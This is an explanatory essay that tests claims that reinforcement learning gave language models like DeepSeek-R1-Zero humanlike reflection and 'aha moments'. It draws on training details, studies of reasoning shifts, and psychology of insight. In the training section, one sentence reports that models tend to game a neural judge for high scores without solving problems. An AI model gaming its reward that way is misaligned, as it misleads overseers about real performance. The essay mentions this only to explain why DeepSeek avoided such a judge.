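# What evidence would show that reinforcement learning gave language models humanlike reasoning strategies

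## The claim and the training behind it

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, often at length, before answering. Developers make these models largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Since early 2025, researchers have reported that this training leads models to check their work, abandon failing approaches and start again, much as people do. The best-known report comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company.

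In January 2025, DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1*, which describes two models. The company trained one of them, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, using reinforcement learning and no worked examples of reasoning. The paper includes part of an intermediate version's answer to an algebra problem: if $a > 1$, find the sum of the real solutions of $\sqrt{a-\sqrt{a+x}}=x$. The model squares both sides, isolates the remaining root, squares again and reaches a fourth-degree equation in $x$. It then writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", goes back to the original equation and starts over.

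The researchers took this as a sign that the model had learned to spend more thinking time on a problem by reconsidering its first approach. They wrote that reflection and the search for alternatives "arise spontaneously", without being programmed. They called the passage an aha moment for the model and for themselves, and concluded that a model given the right incentives "autonomously develops advanced problem-solving strategies". BGR, a technology news site, compared the line to hearing someone think aloud, but credited it to R1, the other model.

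After the "aha", the printed lines repeat the earlier steps: square both sides, isolate the root, get ready to square again. The key to the problem is to treat the fourth-degree equation in $x$ as a quadratic in $a$. It then factors into $(a-x^2-x-1)(a-x^2+x)=0$ and leaves one admissible solution, $x=(\sqrt{4a-3}-1)/2$. The excerpt has gaps and breaks off mid-solution, so this step may well have come later, but the lines DeepSeek printed show an announced insight with no change of method. They also come from a single response, and DeepSeek gave no figure for how often such passages appeared or how often they ended in a right answer.

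*Nature* published the same work in September 2025, with a long supplement, as Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. In January 2026, DeepSeek revised its own report, *DeepSeek-R1*, to match the article. The versions differ in ways that matter here, but this section describes the training first.

### From base model to R1-Zero

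Every language model starts with pretraining, in which the developer trains a neural network to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a stretch of text. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the starting point for both R1-Zero and R1, was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Many developers add mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on selected data that may include worked reasoning. The result is a base model, which continues the text it is given. Given a mathematics question, it may write a solution, or it may write more questions, because exam papers list one question after another. People's written solutions include second thoughts, so a base model may produce those too. Liu, Chen and colleagues reported self-reflection in base models that had not undergone reinforcement learning.

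The usual next step is to fine-tune the base model on examples of good answers. DeepSeek skipped this step for R1-Zero because its researchers suspected that human-written reasoning would limit the model to human habits, and that the model would find better ones on its own. They went straight to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model samples answers and earns a reward when an automatic check finds them correct. Applying RLVR to a base model without first fine-tuning it on reasoning is now called zero-RL.

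In one round of R1-Zero's training, the researchers put a question into a fixed template with instructions for the model to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The model wrote 16 responses, and a program checked each one by comparing a mathematical answer with the known answer or running code against test cases. The model received a reward for a correct response and another for following the format. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training problems because their correctness is hard to check. It also didn't use a second neural network as the judge, since models in training tend to find ways to get high scores from such a judge without solving the problem.

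DeepSeek deliberately kept the template minimal, with no instruction to reflect, to see what the model would do unprompted. But the template was not quite neutral, because it describes a conversation in which an assistant "first thinks about the reasoning process in the mind". A base model continues text in the style of what came before, and in every round of training it was continuing from a sentence about someone thinking.

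The rewards then have to change the model. DeepSeek used an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which grades each response against the others written for the same question. If the group has $G$ responses with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

A positive advantage means that training raises the probability of that response, and a negative one means that training lowers it.

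Suppose one answer in a group of four is right and all four follow the format, so the format reward adds the same amount to each and cancels out. The remaining rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.433. The right answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. If three of the four are right instead, each right answer gets about +0.58 and the wrong one about −1.73. A right answer therefore changes the model more when right answers are rare in its group. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

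The full objective also limits how far one update can shift the probability of a response, and adds a small penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek replaced that copy with the latest version every 400 steps, so the model could drift considerably over a long run. Each step covered 32 questions and 512 responses, and the run lasted 10,400 steps.

A group with no right answer gives no signal, so the base model must already solve some of the problems some of the time. DeepSeek's researchers accept this. They wrote that pretraining had exposed the base model to a great deal of reasoning text, so it could produce plausible candidates, from which reinforcement learning selects the good ones. This makes the claim that "the model learned to reflect" ambiguous. Training might have produced a new behaviour, or it might have made an existing behaviour more frequent, which is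 called amplification.

The other consequence is that every token in a response gets the same credit, because GRPO computes one advantage for the whole response. If a correct response contains three "waits", one that caught an error and two that did nothing, training makes all three more likely. Over many thousands of responses, the useless ones should become less common if they do any harm. But the reward has no term for length, so a reflective phrase that does no harm can become common without ever having helped.

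### Traces learned by imitation

R1, the model DeepSeek offered to the public as a service, got much of its style from a different method, called trace fine-tuning. This is supervised training on reasoning text written by another model or a person. (A reasoning trace is the text a model writes before its final answer, whether or not it records how the model reached that answer.) When the text comes from a stronger model, people usually call the method distillation. Trace fine-tuning uses no rewards. The model learns to predict the given text token by token, as in pretraining, and picks up whatever habits the text has.

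Guo and colleagues describe in the supplement how they made the first batch of such text for R1. They sampled responses from R1-Zero and kept those that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote traces in a natural, conversational style. A language model then rewrote more traces using these as examples, and people checked the results. The motive was "primarily product-driven", because users like reasoning in the first person. R1 writes "I" far more than R1-Zero, which tends to write "we" or avoid the first person.

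The style that many readers of R1 found human came in large part from humans. The researchers wrote that the vivid patterns "primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" and are no sign that the model has acquired humanlike intelligence. They added that the style might win more trust from users than it deserves.

R1 then went through reinforcement learning, a second and much larger round of fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples (some 600,000 of them reasoning), and more reinforcement learning. In one of the printed examples from the larger set, a model minimises a sum of square roots. It begins with "Alright, so I'm trying to solve this problem". Halfway through, it writes "Wait, that seems too simplified. Let me check my steps", goes over five steps, finds nothing wrong and continues. DeepSeek also fine-tuned six smaller models, from the Qwen and Llama families, on the same 800,000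 examples. When one of those models writes "wait", it is imitating R1-style text, and some of that style came from the annotators. Even if such a trace sounds human, it is very poor evidence about what reinforcement learning does.

In DeepSeek's first report, fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on R1's output gave better results than applying reinforcement learning to that same model. A model can therefore score well and correct itself fluently without being trained with reinforcement learning, although its teacher was trained with it extensively.

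Comparing R1-Zero with R1 also suggests that a model can solve problems nearly as well without R1's humanlike, first-person style. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, R1-Zero scored 77.9% and R1 scored 79.8%, according to the revised report. On ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of abstract puzzles run by ARC Prize, they scored 14% and 15%. The first intermediate version of R1, which had been trained on the conversational examples, scored only 59.0% on AIME. DeepSeek attributes the drop to the small size of that first dataset, which seems reasonable, and later reinforcement learning made up the loss.

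### What DeepSeek measured

For R1-Zero itself there are three main measurements: accuracy, length, and a count of words.

Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during the training run. (The January 2025 report gives the final figure as 71.0%. Both versions report 86.7% when the model answers each question many times and its most common answer is used.) The average human contestant scored 37.8%. On MATH, another set of competition problems, accuracy soon reached 90% or more on the easier levels and climbed from about 55% to about 90% on the hardest. With no fine-tuning stage in between, reinforcement learning is the obvious cause of these gains. But everything about the responses changed together during training, including reflection, so accuracy alone is not enough to identify which changes produced the gains.

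Responses also grew longer, into the thousands of tokens. In its revised text, DeepSeek attributes this growth to the model alone, "driven solely by intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications". But the researchers also write that accuracy and length both jumped as a result of doubling the maximum response length at step 8,200, from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. That external change contributed to the jump, although the steady growth before it may well be the model's own.

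The word count comes closest to a measurement of reflection. Three experts each suggested words that signal reflection, then merged their suggestions into a list of ten: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". Guo and colleagues counted these words through training and found a five- to sevenfold rise. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. The researchers conclude that the model learns different forms of reflection at different stages.

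These figures are hard to interpret because they are counts rather than rates, and the responses were getting longer over the same period. If length had risen tenfold and reflective words sixfold, the published count would look the same even though reflective words had become less frequent. "But" and "however" are also common in any long piece of mathematical prose, whether or not anyone is reconsidering anything. The spikes in "wait" begin at about the time the researchers raised the length limit, so the model may have learned a new way of reflecting by then, or longer responses may just have had more room for the word. A rate per thousand tokens would help to distinguish these explanations, and a second run with the length limit unchanged would help more.

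### What changed for *Nature*

Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* described R1 as probably the first major language model to undergo peer review, which it did for the *Nature* article. The magazine reported that the DeepSeek team responded to the reviewers' comments by making its descriptions less anthropomorphic and adding technical detail, including about the data behind the model.

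The January 2025 text called the "aha moment" a testament to the model's growing reasoning abilities and a sign that reinforcement learning could unlock "new levels of intelligence in artificial systems". The revised text refers instead to "higher levels of capabilities in LLMs" and drops the sentence about an aha moment for the model. The term originally referred to the algebra passage and to a phase in which the model learned to re-evaluate its approach, but in the revision it refers to a sudden increase in the use of "wait" during training. Readers can check for that increase, though it is much less significant than an insight.

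The revised text still uses the terms "self-evolution" and "thinking time", and still describes a model that develops strategies autonomously. The algebra passage also remains, under a caption about rethinking in "an anthropomorphic tone". The disclaimer about engineered heuristics applies to R1 and its rewritten traces, not to R1-Zero's behaviour.

The added detail on data may matter more than the wording. Guo and colleagues say that the base model was trained on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic text added on purpose, but that some of those pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models. The base model may therefore have learned indirectly from other language models. "No worked examples of reasoning" accurately describes the stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning, but not R1-Zero's training as a whole.

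### Four claims in one

The claim that reinforcement learning gave R1-Zero humanlike reasoning strategies combines four claims: a certain behaviour is present in the traces, it helps produce the answer, reinforcement learning caused it, and it resembles what people do. These are easy to conflate because a single striking passage seems to support them all. A small made-up case shows how some can be true without the others.

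Suppose a model asked to multiply 17 by 24 writes 408, then "Wait, let me check", works out the product again, gets 408 and answers 408. The model did check its answer, because it redid the multiplication instead of just writing "wait". But if cutting the check out of the trace leaves the answer the same, here and on every other product anyone tries, then the check doesn't affect the model's answers.

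If the model first writes 398 and the check changes it to 408, the check has corrected a wrong answer. If the model also checks mainly where its first attempt is likely to be wrong, checking can fairly be called a strategy, meaning a procedure that affects the outcome and is used selectively where it suits the problem. But if samples from the base model show it checking its products in the same way and equally often, reinforcement learning did not produce the check, even though it is useful.

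Suppose instead that the base model never checked its work, and that checking appeared during zero-RL but not in a matched run with random rewards. We could then attribute the checking to reinforcement learning. But the model might check by computing the product eleven times and taking the most common result, which is effective but which few people do when multiplying by hand.

The third and fourth claims can even conflict. The most obvious source of a model's humanlike second thoughts is human writing, which it sees in pretraining or in traces that annotators have polished. So the more a trace sounds like a person talking, the more reason there is to question whether reinforcement learning contributed much to it. DeepSeek's researchers chose zero-RL because they wanted to free the model from human examples so that it could explore "superior, non-human-like reasoning pathways", yet R1-Zero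 sounds like a person in the passage that made it famous.

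## What would count as an "aha moment"

Other researchers have followed DeepSeek in using "aha moment" to mean a sudden change during training, a shift in reasoning within one response, or a word like "wait". These are easy to confuse, but evidence of one is only weak evidence of the others.

Researchers look for a sudden change during training by saving copies of the model at intervals, called checkpoints, giving each the same problems, and checking for an abrupt rise in accuracy or in some behaviour. A reasoning shift is a point within a single trace where the model abandons one approach for another, whether or not this helps. A revision marker is a word or phrase, such as "wait" or "hmm", that often opens a reconsideration. A simple program can count revision markers, but finding a reasoning shift means reading the trace and following the argument.

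Each can occur without the others. *Understanding Aha Moments* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) mentions a replication of R1-Zero's training in which the model learned complex self-correction but never adopted the "wait, wait" style. Conversely, Sea AI Lab's *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training* describes "superficial" reflections that don't lead to better solutions. Longer responses are also an unreliable sign, because GRPO has a bias that lengthens responses during training, especially wrong ones, according to *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025).

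Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *AhaPro*, measured how often apparent reconsideration is substantive. They gave eleven recent models 400 rebus puzzles, which encode a word or phrase in pictures, puns and the placement of characters. They first collected every candidate in the traces, meaning any reflective phrase, failed check or change of answer. They counted a candidate as substantive only if the model already had an interpretation, changed it in response to something identifiable, and based the change on evidence in the puzzle. The share of candidates that passed ranged from 15% for Kimi K2.6 to 67% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and was below half for most of the models. The comparison between models is loose, since the recorded traces averaged 105 characters per puzzle for GPT-5.6 Sol and over 19,000 for Kimi K3, and the short ones are presumably summaries.

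### Sounding like someone thinking

Yang and colleagues focus on the tone of the traces. They compared four models trained to imitate R1's traces with ordinary instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models of the same sizes. The tasks were logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, and Countdown, in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. The R1-style models tended to open sentences with "Okay", "Hmm" and "Wait", while the others more often used words like "First" and "Determine". The R1-style models also wrote "I" where the others wrote "we", which the researchers took to suggest greater self-awareness.

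A more mundane explanation is that these four models learned by copying R1, whose first-person style came from rewritten training traces. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

Yang and colleagues measured a model's certainty by averaging the probability it gave to the words in each sentence, and found that sentences such as "Is that possible?" tended to have low probabilities. On Countdown, the R1-style models became less certain as the problems got harder, as one would expect if second thoughts were a response to difficulty. On the truth-teller puzzles, they became more certain as the problems got harder, perhaps because more of the trace restated the clues. Average certainty therefore depends a good deal on the kind of text a task calls for, so it is a poor measure of reflection by itself.

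### Insight in people

Psychologists have a narrower idea of an aha moment. In the 1910s Wolfgang Köhler watched chimpanzees stack boxes to reach bananas, and took this as a sudden grasp of the situation. Karl Duncker later gave people a candle, some matches and a box of tacks, and asked them to fix the candle to a wall. The solution is to stop thinking of the box as a container and tack it up as a shelf. Stellan Ohlsson's representational change theory explains such cases by restructuring. The solver first represents the problem in a way that rules out the solution, gets stuck, and can reach the solution once the representation changes.

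Another puzzle of this kind is how to put 17 animals in four pens with an odd number in each. Four odd numbers always add up to an even number, so this is impossible if the pens are separate. But the rules don't forbid putting one pen inside another. If all 17 animals are in the innermost pen and the other three pens surround it, every pen holds 17.

Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987), in *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, looked for an outward sign of insight by having people mark, every 15 seconds, how close they felt to solving a problem on a line running from cold to hot. The first experiment compared insight puzzles with multistep puzzles and had usable ratings from 19 people. The second compared insight problems with school algebra and had usable ratings from 39. Warmth climbed gradually on algebra problems but changed little on insight problems until people found the solution.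 The difference was modest. The correlation between problem type and how gradually warmth rose was about 0.25 in the first experiment and 0.33 in the second. People could also predict fairly well which algebra problems they would solve, but had almost no idea which insight problems they would.

Metcalfe and Wiebe proposed defining insight by this pattern of flat warmth followed by a late jump. They also cited an earlier experiment by Metcalfe in which people who gave wrong answers tended to report gradually rising warmth, so a feeling of steady progress doesn't always mean that someone is approaching the right answer.

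Later work casts doubt on the definition. Laukkonen and Tangen (2018), in *How to Detect Insight Moments in Problem Solving Experiments*, had 80 students rate their warmth and report after each answer whether they had experienced an aha. People who had more jumps in warmth tended to report more ahas, but on individual problems the two measures were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.08. People reported an aha 76% of the time when warmth jumped and 51% of the time when it rose gradually. Laukkonen and Tangen argue that a person can feel steady progress along the wrong path and then suddenly see the right one, and they prefer to rely on the self-report. Kizilirmak, Serger and colleagues (2018), in *Feelings-of-Warmth Increase More Abruptly for Verbal Riddles*, found that warmth rose more abruptly for riddles that people solved with an aha, but Hedne, Norman and Metcalfe (2016), in *Intuitive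 Feelings of Warmth and Confidence in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving*, found no difference in warmth when people worked out magic tricks.

### What a trace could show

Of these criteria, restructuring would be the easiest to see in a trace. In DeepSeek's algebra problem, switching to solving the equation as a quadratic in $a$ would have counted as restructuring, whether or not the model wrote "aha", and a reader could have checked it line by line.

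Suddenness is harder to test. The psychology paper *The Aha! experience is associated with a drop in the perceived difficulty* notes that people who solve a problem analytically can usually report the steps that led them to the answer, while those who solve it by insight report finding the answer suddenly. A trace consists of reported steps, so on its face it looks like analysis. The nearest counterpart to warmth ratings would be to stop the model at regular points and measure how strongly it already favours its final answer. Goodfire's *reasoning theater* tracks something close to this using the model's internal activity. A curve that stayed flat and then jumped at a reasoning shift would resemble Metcalfe and Wiebe's pattern, but it would measure how settled the answer is. Warmth ratings instead record how close people feel to a solution, which they often misjudge.

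A trace can't establish that a model felt an insight. The model may write "aha" because people write it when describing their own discoveries. People could in principle also report insight without feeling it, but Laukkonen and Tangen can point to differences in eye movements, brain activity and accuracy that accompany such reports. In *AhaPro*, Guo and colleagues accept that traces can't establish whether an aha occurs inside a model, and add that one could occur without appearing in the text.

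The human studies also suggest that solutions reached through insight are more likely to be correct. Hedne and colleagues found higher accuracy for solutions that people attributed to insight, and Webb, Little and Cropper (2016), in *Insight Is Not in the Problem*, found a similar link on puzzles designed to elicit it. These results aren't directly comparable to the accuracy of a model's answers after reasoning shifts, because people report an aha once they have a solution, whereas a reasoning shift counts even if it doesn't produce one. A fair human comparison would include every time someone abandoned one approach and tried another.

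### A definition for use during training

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, turned the aha moment into something a program can detect. Let $P_k(\checkmark\mid q)$ be the probability that checkpoint $k$ answers problem $q$ correctly, and let $S=1$ mean that a trace contains a reasoning shift. An aha moment occurs on problem $q$ at checkpoint $k$ if:

1. $P_i(\checkmark\mid q)<\delta_1$ for every earlier checkpoint $i<k$ (the model used to fail on this problem);
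2. $P_i(S=1\mid q)<\delta_2$ for every earlier checkpoint $i<k$ (it rarely shifted on this problem);
3. $P_k(\checkmark\mid q,S=1)-P_k(\checkmark\mid q)>\delta_3$ (it now does better when it shifts than it does overall).

This definition requires a change during training and a useful reasoning shift at the same point, so it is stricter than requiring either alone. How strict it is depends on the thresholds. The researchers estimated each probability from eight responses and set each threshold at 1/8 by default. An estimate below 1/8 must therefore be zero, so at every earlier checkpoint all eight responses must be wrong and none may contain a shift.

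The definition also guarantees that aha moments are rare. Any aha moment involves at least one correct response, so with these thresholds a problem that has qualified once can't qualify again at a later checkpoint. With 20 checkpoints, at most 5% of problem-checkpoint pairs could count, however good the model became at reconsidering. A model that usefully changed course on every problem from the start of training would have no aha moments.

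D'Aliberti and Ribeiro found rates far below that ceiling. For their smallest model on mathematics, with the first two thresholds at 1/8 or 2/8, between 0.05% and 0.57% of the pairs qualified. The rate depended on the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words.

One of their examples looks quite convincing. The problem asks for the minimum of $\frac1a+\frac1b+\frac4c+\frac{16}d$, where the four numbers are positive and add up to 1. The model first got infinity. It then wrote "Instead, let's consider another strategy", used a standard inequality and correctly answered 64. But this was the only one of the eight responses with a shift, and the only correct one, so the performance gain of 87.5 points is based on a single response. Another example, with the same figures, asks for a sum of absolute values. The printed answer is −1/27, but the correct answer is 27, so the automatic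 marking seems to have gone wrong.

### A million traces

Most of the paper's evidence concerns ordinary reasoning shifts, which are much more common. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro used GRPO to train three instruction-tuned models. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B separately on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding vehicles around a crowded grid to free one car. They trained the larger Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B on mathematics only. Each model wrote eight responses to every test item at up to 20 checkpoints and four temperatures, which produced 1.04 million traces in total. The test items were the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500, 130 crossword clues or 500 Rush Hour boards, depending on the task.

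To find the shifts, a program searched each trace for revision markers. If it found any, GPT-4o acted as an LLM judge (a language model used in place of a human coder) and decided whether the model that wrote the trace had really changed course. The distinction is not sharp, and volunteers who labelled 20 of the traces agreed with one another only moderately.

GPT-4o found shifts in 6.3% of the traces. For the 1.5B model, 2.57% of traces with a shift were correct, compared with 16.44% of traces without one. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro conclude that shifts are "symptoms of unstable inference behavior" and don't function as self-correction.

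That pooled comparison is misleading. The table below rebuilds it from the rates that the paper gives for each domain, with approximate counts.

| Domain (1.5B model) | Traces | Traces with a shift | Correct, with a shift | Correct, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswords | 83,200 | 1,015 (1.2%) | 20.1% | 9.6% |
| Mathematics | 320,000 | 8,470 (2.6%) | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Rush Hour | 320,000 | 45,820 (14.3%) | about 0% | about 0% |
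| All | 723,200 | 55,300 (7.6%) | 2.6% | 16.4% |

Rush Hour accounts for 83% of the traces with a shift but only 41% of those without, and the model almost never solves a Rush Hour puzzle whether it shifts or not. The shifted traces would therefore have done worse on average even if shifting made no difference. If every trace had the average accuracy for its domain (9.7% in crosswords, 32.2% in mathematics and roughly zero in Rush Hour), the pooled accuracy would still be 5.1% with a shift and 16.2% without. The mix of domains therefore accounts for about 11 of the 14 percentage points between the two groups.

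Without Rush Hour, traces with a shift are correct 15.0% of the time, and traces without one 27.9%. The gap in percentage points is nearly as wide as before, but it now comes from mathematics, where there is a real difference to explain. Shifted traces are now correct about half as often as the others, compared with about a sixth as often in the pooled figures. Leaving out Rush Hour also lowers the overall rate of shifts across all three models from 6.3% to about 2.8%.

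### Do shifts cause errors?

In mathematics, the 1.5B model's traces with a shift were correct 18.35 percentage points less often than its other traces, partly because the model shifts more on hard problems. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro accounted for this by adding problem fixed effects to their regression, which in effect compares responses to the same problem. This reduced the deficit by more than half in all three models, from 18.35 points to 8.3 for the 1.5B model, from 38 to 8 for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 18 to 5 for Llama.

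The rest may not be harm caused by the shift either. Two responses to the same problem can differ before any shift happens, and an earlier mistake can make a shift more likely. The mathematics prompt also set a limit of 750 tokens, so a response that started over had less room to finish. A better test would cut traces off just before a shift, have the model continue each one many times, and compare the continuations that changed course with those that didn't. Even then, whether a continuation changed course might depend on something else about it, so the best version would decide at random which continuations change course.

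The crossword result goes the other way, with shifted traces correct 10.5 points more often. At the lowest temperature the advantage was 28 points, and at the highest it became a deficit of 4.5. But there were only about a thousand shifted traces on 130 clues, and with problem fixed effects the advantage shrank to 3.3 points, which could easily be chance. The paper elsewhere reports a deficit of 6.2 points for the same number of crossword traces. The results at the four temperatures add up to the positive figure, so it is probably right, but the crossword result is weak evidence either way.

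These shifts may also not have been fully spontaneous. The crossword prompt instructs the model to write "Wait, we need to reconsider" whenever a check fails, and includes a worked example of a failed attempt. The mathematics prompt instructs the model to repeat its steps if it spots an error. R1-Zero's template has no such instructions.

Reinforcement learning also didn't change these models very much. The 1.5B model went from 31% to 35% on mathematics and from 7.7% to 10% on crosswords, the 7B model from 61.6% to 66.4%, and Llama from 40.2% to 48.4%. R1-Zero improved far more, on a harder test, with over ten times as many training steps and much longer responses. If useful reconsideration appears only after long training that allows long responses, this experiment would have missed it.

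d'Aliberti and Ribeiro did test R1 itself on MATH-500. Their tables put its rate of shifts at about 5% (a much lower range in the main text looks like a leftover from an earlier draft), with 20% of the shifted traces correct and 54% of the others. But 54% is a strangely low score for R1, given that even R1-Zero reached about 90% on the hardest level of MATH. The prompt, with its token limit, may have cramped the model. GPT-4o also saw only the first 4,096 characters of each trace, so it would have missed any shift that came later.

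MATH-500 may be a poor benchmark for finding aha moments. When Guo and colleagues compared tasks for *AhaPro*, they counted 0.53 aha moments per problem on rebus puzzles, 0.32 on AIME 2024 and 0.03 on MATH-500.

### Telling a model to reconsider

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro also ran an experiment in which they caused the reconsideration themselves. After the model had answered, they queried it again with an added line: "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." On MATH-500, the 1.5B model's accuracy rose by 8.41 points, from 32.2% to 40.6%. The gain was larger, about 15 points, on the fifth of responses where the model had been least certain of its words. Crosswords improved by half a point and Rush Hour hardly at all.

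The 8.41-point gain came from a second pass in which the model corrected 50,574 wrong answers and changed 23,500 right answers to wrong ones. Because it had started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones, it corrected 23% of the wrong answers and spoiled 23% of the right ones. Random changes would have corrected far fewer answers, so the model did some useful mathematics on the second pass. But at those rates, a model that started with more than half its answers right would lose accuracy.

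Results on the larger models were mixed. Qwen2.5-7B gained 6.0 points, but Llama lost 4.2 because its second pass changed 37% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected only 22% of its wrong answers. This makes it hard to accept the paper's claim that triggered reconsideration "reliably improves accuracy". The experiment also lacked a comparison with a second pass that used a neutral prompt, so the gain may have come from the instruction to reconsider or from a second attempt with more tokens.

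Qwen Pilot (2026), a team at Alibaba, uses the term "oops moment" for a response in which the model reaches a correct result, begins a needless round of self-reflection and changes the result to a wrong one. The team saw such responses while applying zero-RL to Qwen2.5-32B. In one, the model had the correct answer, 3507, then wrote "Wait, let me double check", brought in constraints that weren't part of the problem, and answered 15. In another, it changed its answer from 11 to 17 after "re-examining the problem". Someone who counted reflective words or judged only by tone would classify both as reflection.

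Qwen Pilot describes oops moments as prevalent. *AhaPro* gives an idea of the rates in more recent models, although it used rebus puzzles and didn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues compared the first answer in each trace with the last. Qwen 3.8 Max corrected 23% of its wrong first answers and changed 6% of its right ones to wrong ones. MiniMax M3 corrected 4% and changed 11% to wrong ones, but its accuracy still rose slightly because nearly all of its first answers were wrong. Accuracy rose between the first and last answers for all eleven models, by 0.6 to 11.4 points.

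The models also dropped some of the better interpretations they found during a substantive aha, between 8% and 60% of them depending on the model. To see whether earlier reasoning was getting in the way, Guo and colleagues took two Qwen models at points where the models had noticed a conflict in the evidence but still held a wrong answer. They deleted the reasoning so far, kept the puzzle and a summary of the evidence, and let the models continue. The rate at which the models stuck with their wrong answer fell from 57% to 25% for Qwen 3.7 Plus and from 48% to 9% for Qwen 3.8 Max. Correct answers rose much less, from 10% to 18% and from 11% to 16%, and the models made more mistakes on puzzles they had already got right. In Ohlsson's terms, deleting the reasoning freed the models from a bad representation of the problem much more often than it led them to a good one.

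## How researchers code reasoning traces

Every rate in the previous section depends on a person or program deciding which passages count as a reasoning shift. Psychologists call this coding. They divide a record of someone's thinking into segments and label each one using a coding scheme, a set of defined categories with rules for applying them. Researchers who study language models have borrowed the practice, and some of the schemes, from studies of people.

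### Thinking aloud

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence research, studied problem solving by asking people to talk while they worked. In *Human Problem Solving* (1972), they turned the resulting records, called think-aloud protocols, into problem-behaviour graphs. Each node is a state of knowledge, meaning what the person has worked out so far, and an arrow to the right leads to the next state. If the person returns to an earlier state, the coder draws that state again on a new line underneath.

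In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers to make 24. Given 1, 2, 3 and 4, the player adds 3 and 4, is left with 1, 2 and 7, and sees no way forward. They go back and multiply 3 by 4, which leaves 1, 2 and 12, and then 2 × 12 × 1 gives 24. A graph of these steps has two lines, one for each attempt, and the drop from the first to the second is the backtrack. It counts as a backtrack because the player returned to the original numbers, whether or not they said "wait".

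Simon and the psychologist Anders Ericsson later worked out when such reports are trustworthy, most fully in their book *Protocol Analysis*. They argued that people can report what they are attending to because it is already in short-term memory. Saying it aloud, or putting a mental image into words, may slow people down but shouldn't change the course of their thinking. Asking them to explain or justify each step can change it, because they then have to think about things they would otherwise have ignored. Reports made afterwards are reliable only if the task was short and has just ended. After a longer delay, people fill gaps in their memory with what they suppose they must have thought. A good experimenter therefore asks people to say whatever comes to mind without explaining it.

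The method became less popular in cognitive science, largely because coding by hand is so slow that classic studies had only one or a few participants. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, automated the coding. They had 640 people think aloud online while each working on ten Game of 24 problems, with three minutes per problem. Participants said nothing relevant in about a fifth of the trials, even though a voice detector prompted them when they went quiet. Excluding these trials and some others left 4,947. A speech recogniser transcribed the recordings, and a language model turned each transcript into a search graph much like Newell and Simon's, in which each node is the set of numbers still available and each arrow is an arithmetic operation.

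Two of the researchers also coded 50 trials by hand, which took them 8 hours and 15 minutes on average. At that pace, the whole set would have taken 816 hours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet coded the whole set in under two hours for $74. The researchers measured disagreement by how much editing it takes to turn one coder's graph into another's. All seven language models they tried agreed with the human coders less than the humans agreed with each other, though the best three came fairly close.

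The gap may be small, but the choice of coder affected the results. In Claude's graphs, people who set themselves exactly one subgoal solved 65% of problems, compared with 53% for those who set none. Patterns like this were weaker or no longer significant in graphs from the two next-best models. Those models made more coding errors, so Claude's graphs are probably more accurate, but a team using a different model might have reported no effect.

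Wurgaft and colleagues also had 60 people play without being asked to think aloud. This group solved 53% of the problems, compared with 49% for people who thought aloud, and was about seven seconds faster. The same problems were hard for both groups. These results and an earlier meta-analysis of 94 studies fit Ericsson and Simon's view that talking slows thinking without redirecting it.

Their argument doesn't carry over to language models, because it rests on how human short-term memory works. RLVR also makes every token of a successful trace more likely, whereas participants in think-aloud studies aren't rewarded for their wording. Coding a trace can establish what the text contains, but other experiments are needed to find out whether the text records how the model reached its answer.

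### Schoenfeld's episodes

Newell and Simon's graphs suit puzzles with clear states and moves. Alan Schoenfeld, who studies mathematics education, used hundreds of hours of videotape to develop a coarser scheme for describing how people tackle open-ended mathematics. In *Mathematical Problem Solving* (1985), he divided each session into episodes of six kinds: reading, analysis, planning, implementation, exploration and verification. Monitoring, in which solvers assess their own progress, later became a seventh category.

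Schoenfeld found that students often failed on problems they knew enough to solve. Many read the question, started exploring at once and stuck with an unproductive approach. The stronger solvers he filmed kept checking whether their approach was working. His scheme therefore suits studies of whether a model manages its own reasoning.

In *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the seven categories to 38 of R1's responses to mathematics questions from the SAT, an American college admission test. Trained annotators assigned one category to each of the 3,087 sentences. A sentence is a much smaller unit than one of Schoenfeld's episodes, which could last minutes, and a solver might do some planning and arithmetic during a single verification. To keep some of that structure, the researchers also labelled each of the 915 paragraphs as general,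 exploring or verifying, so that a sentence could count as planning within a verification.

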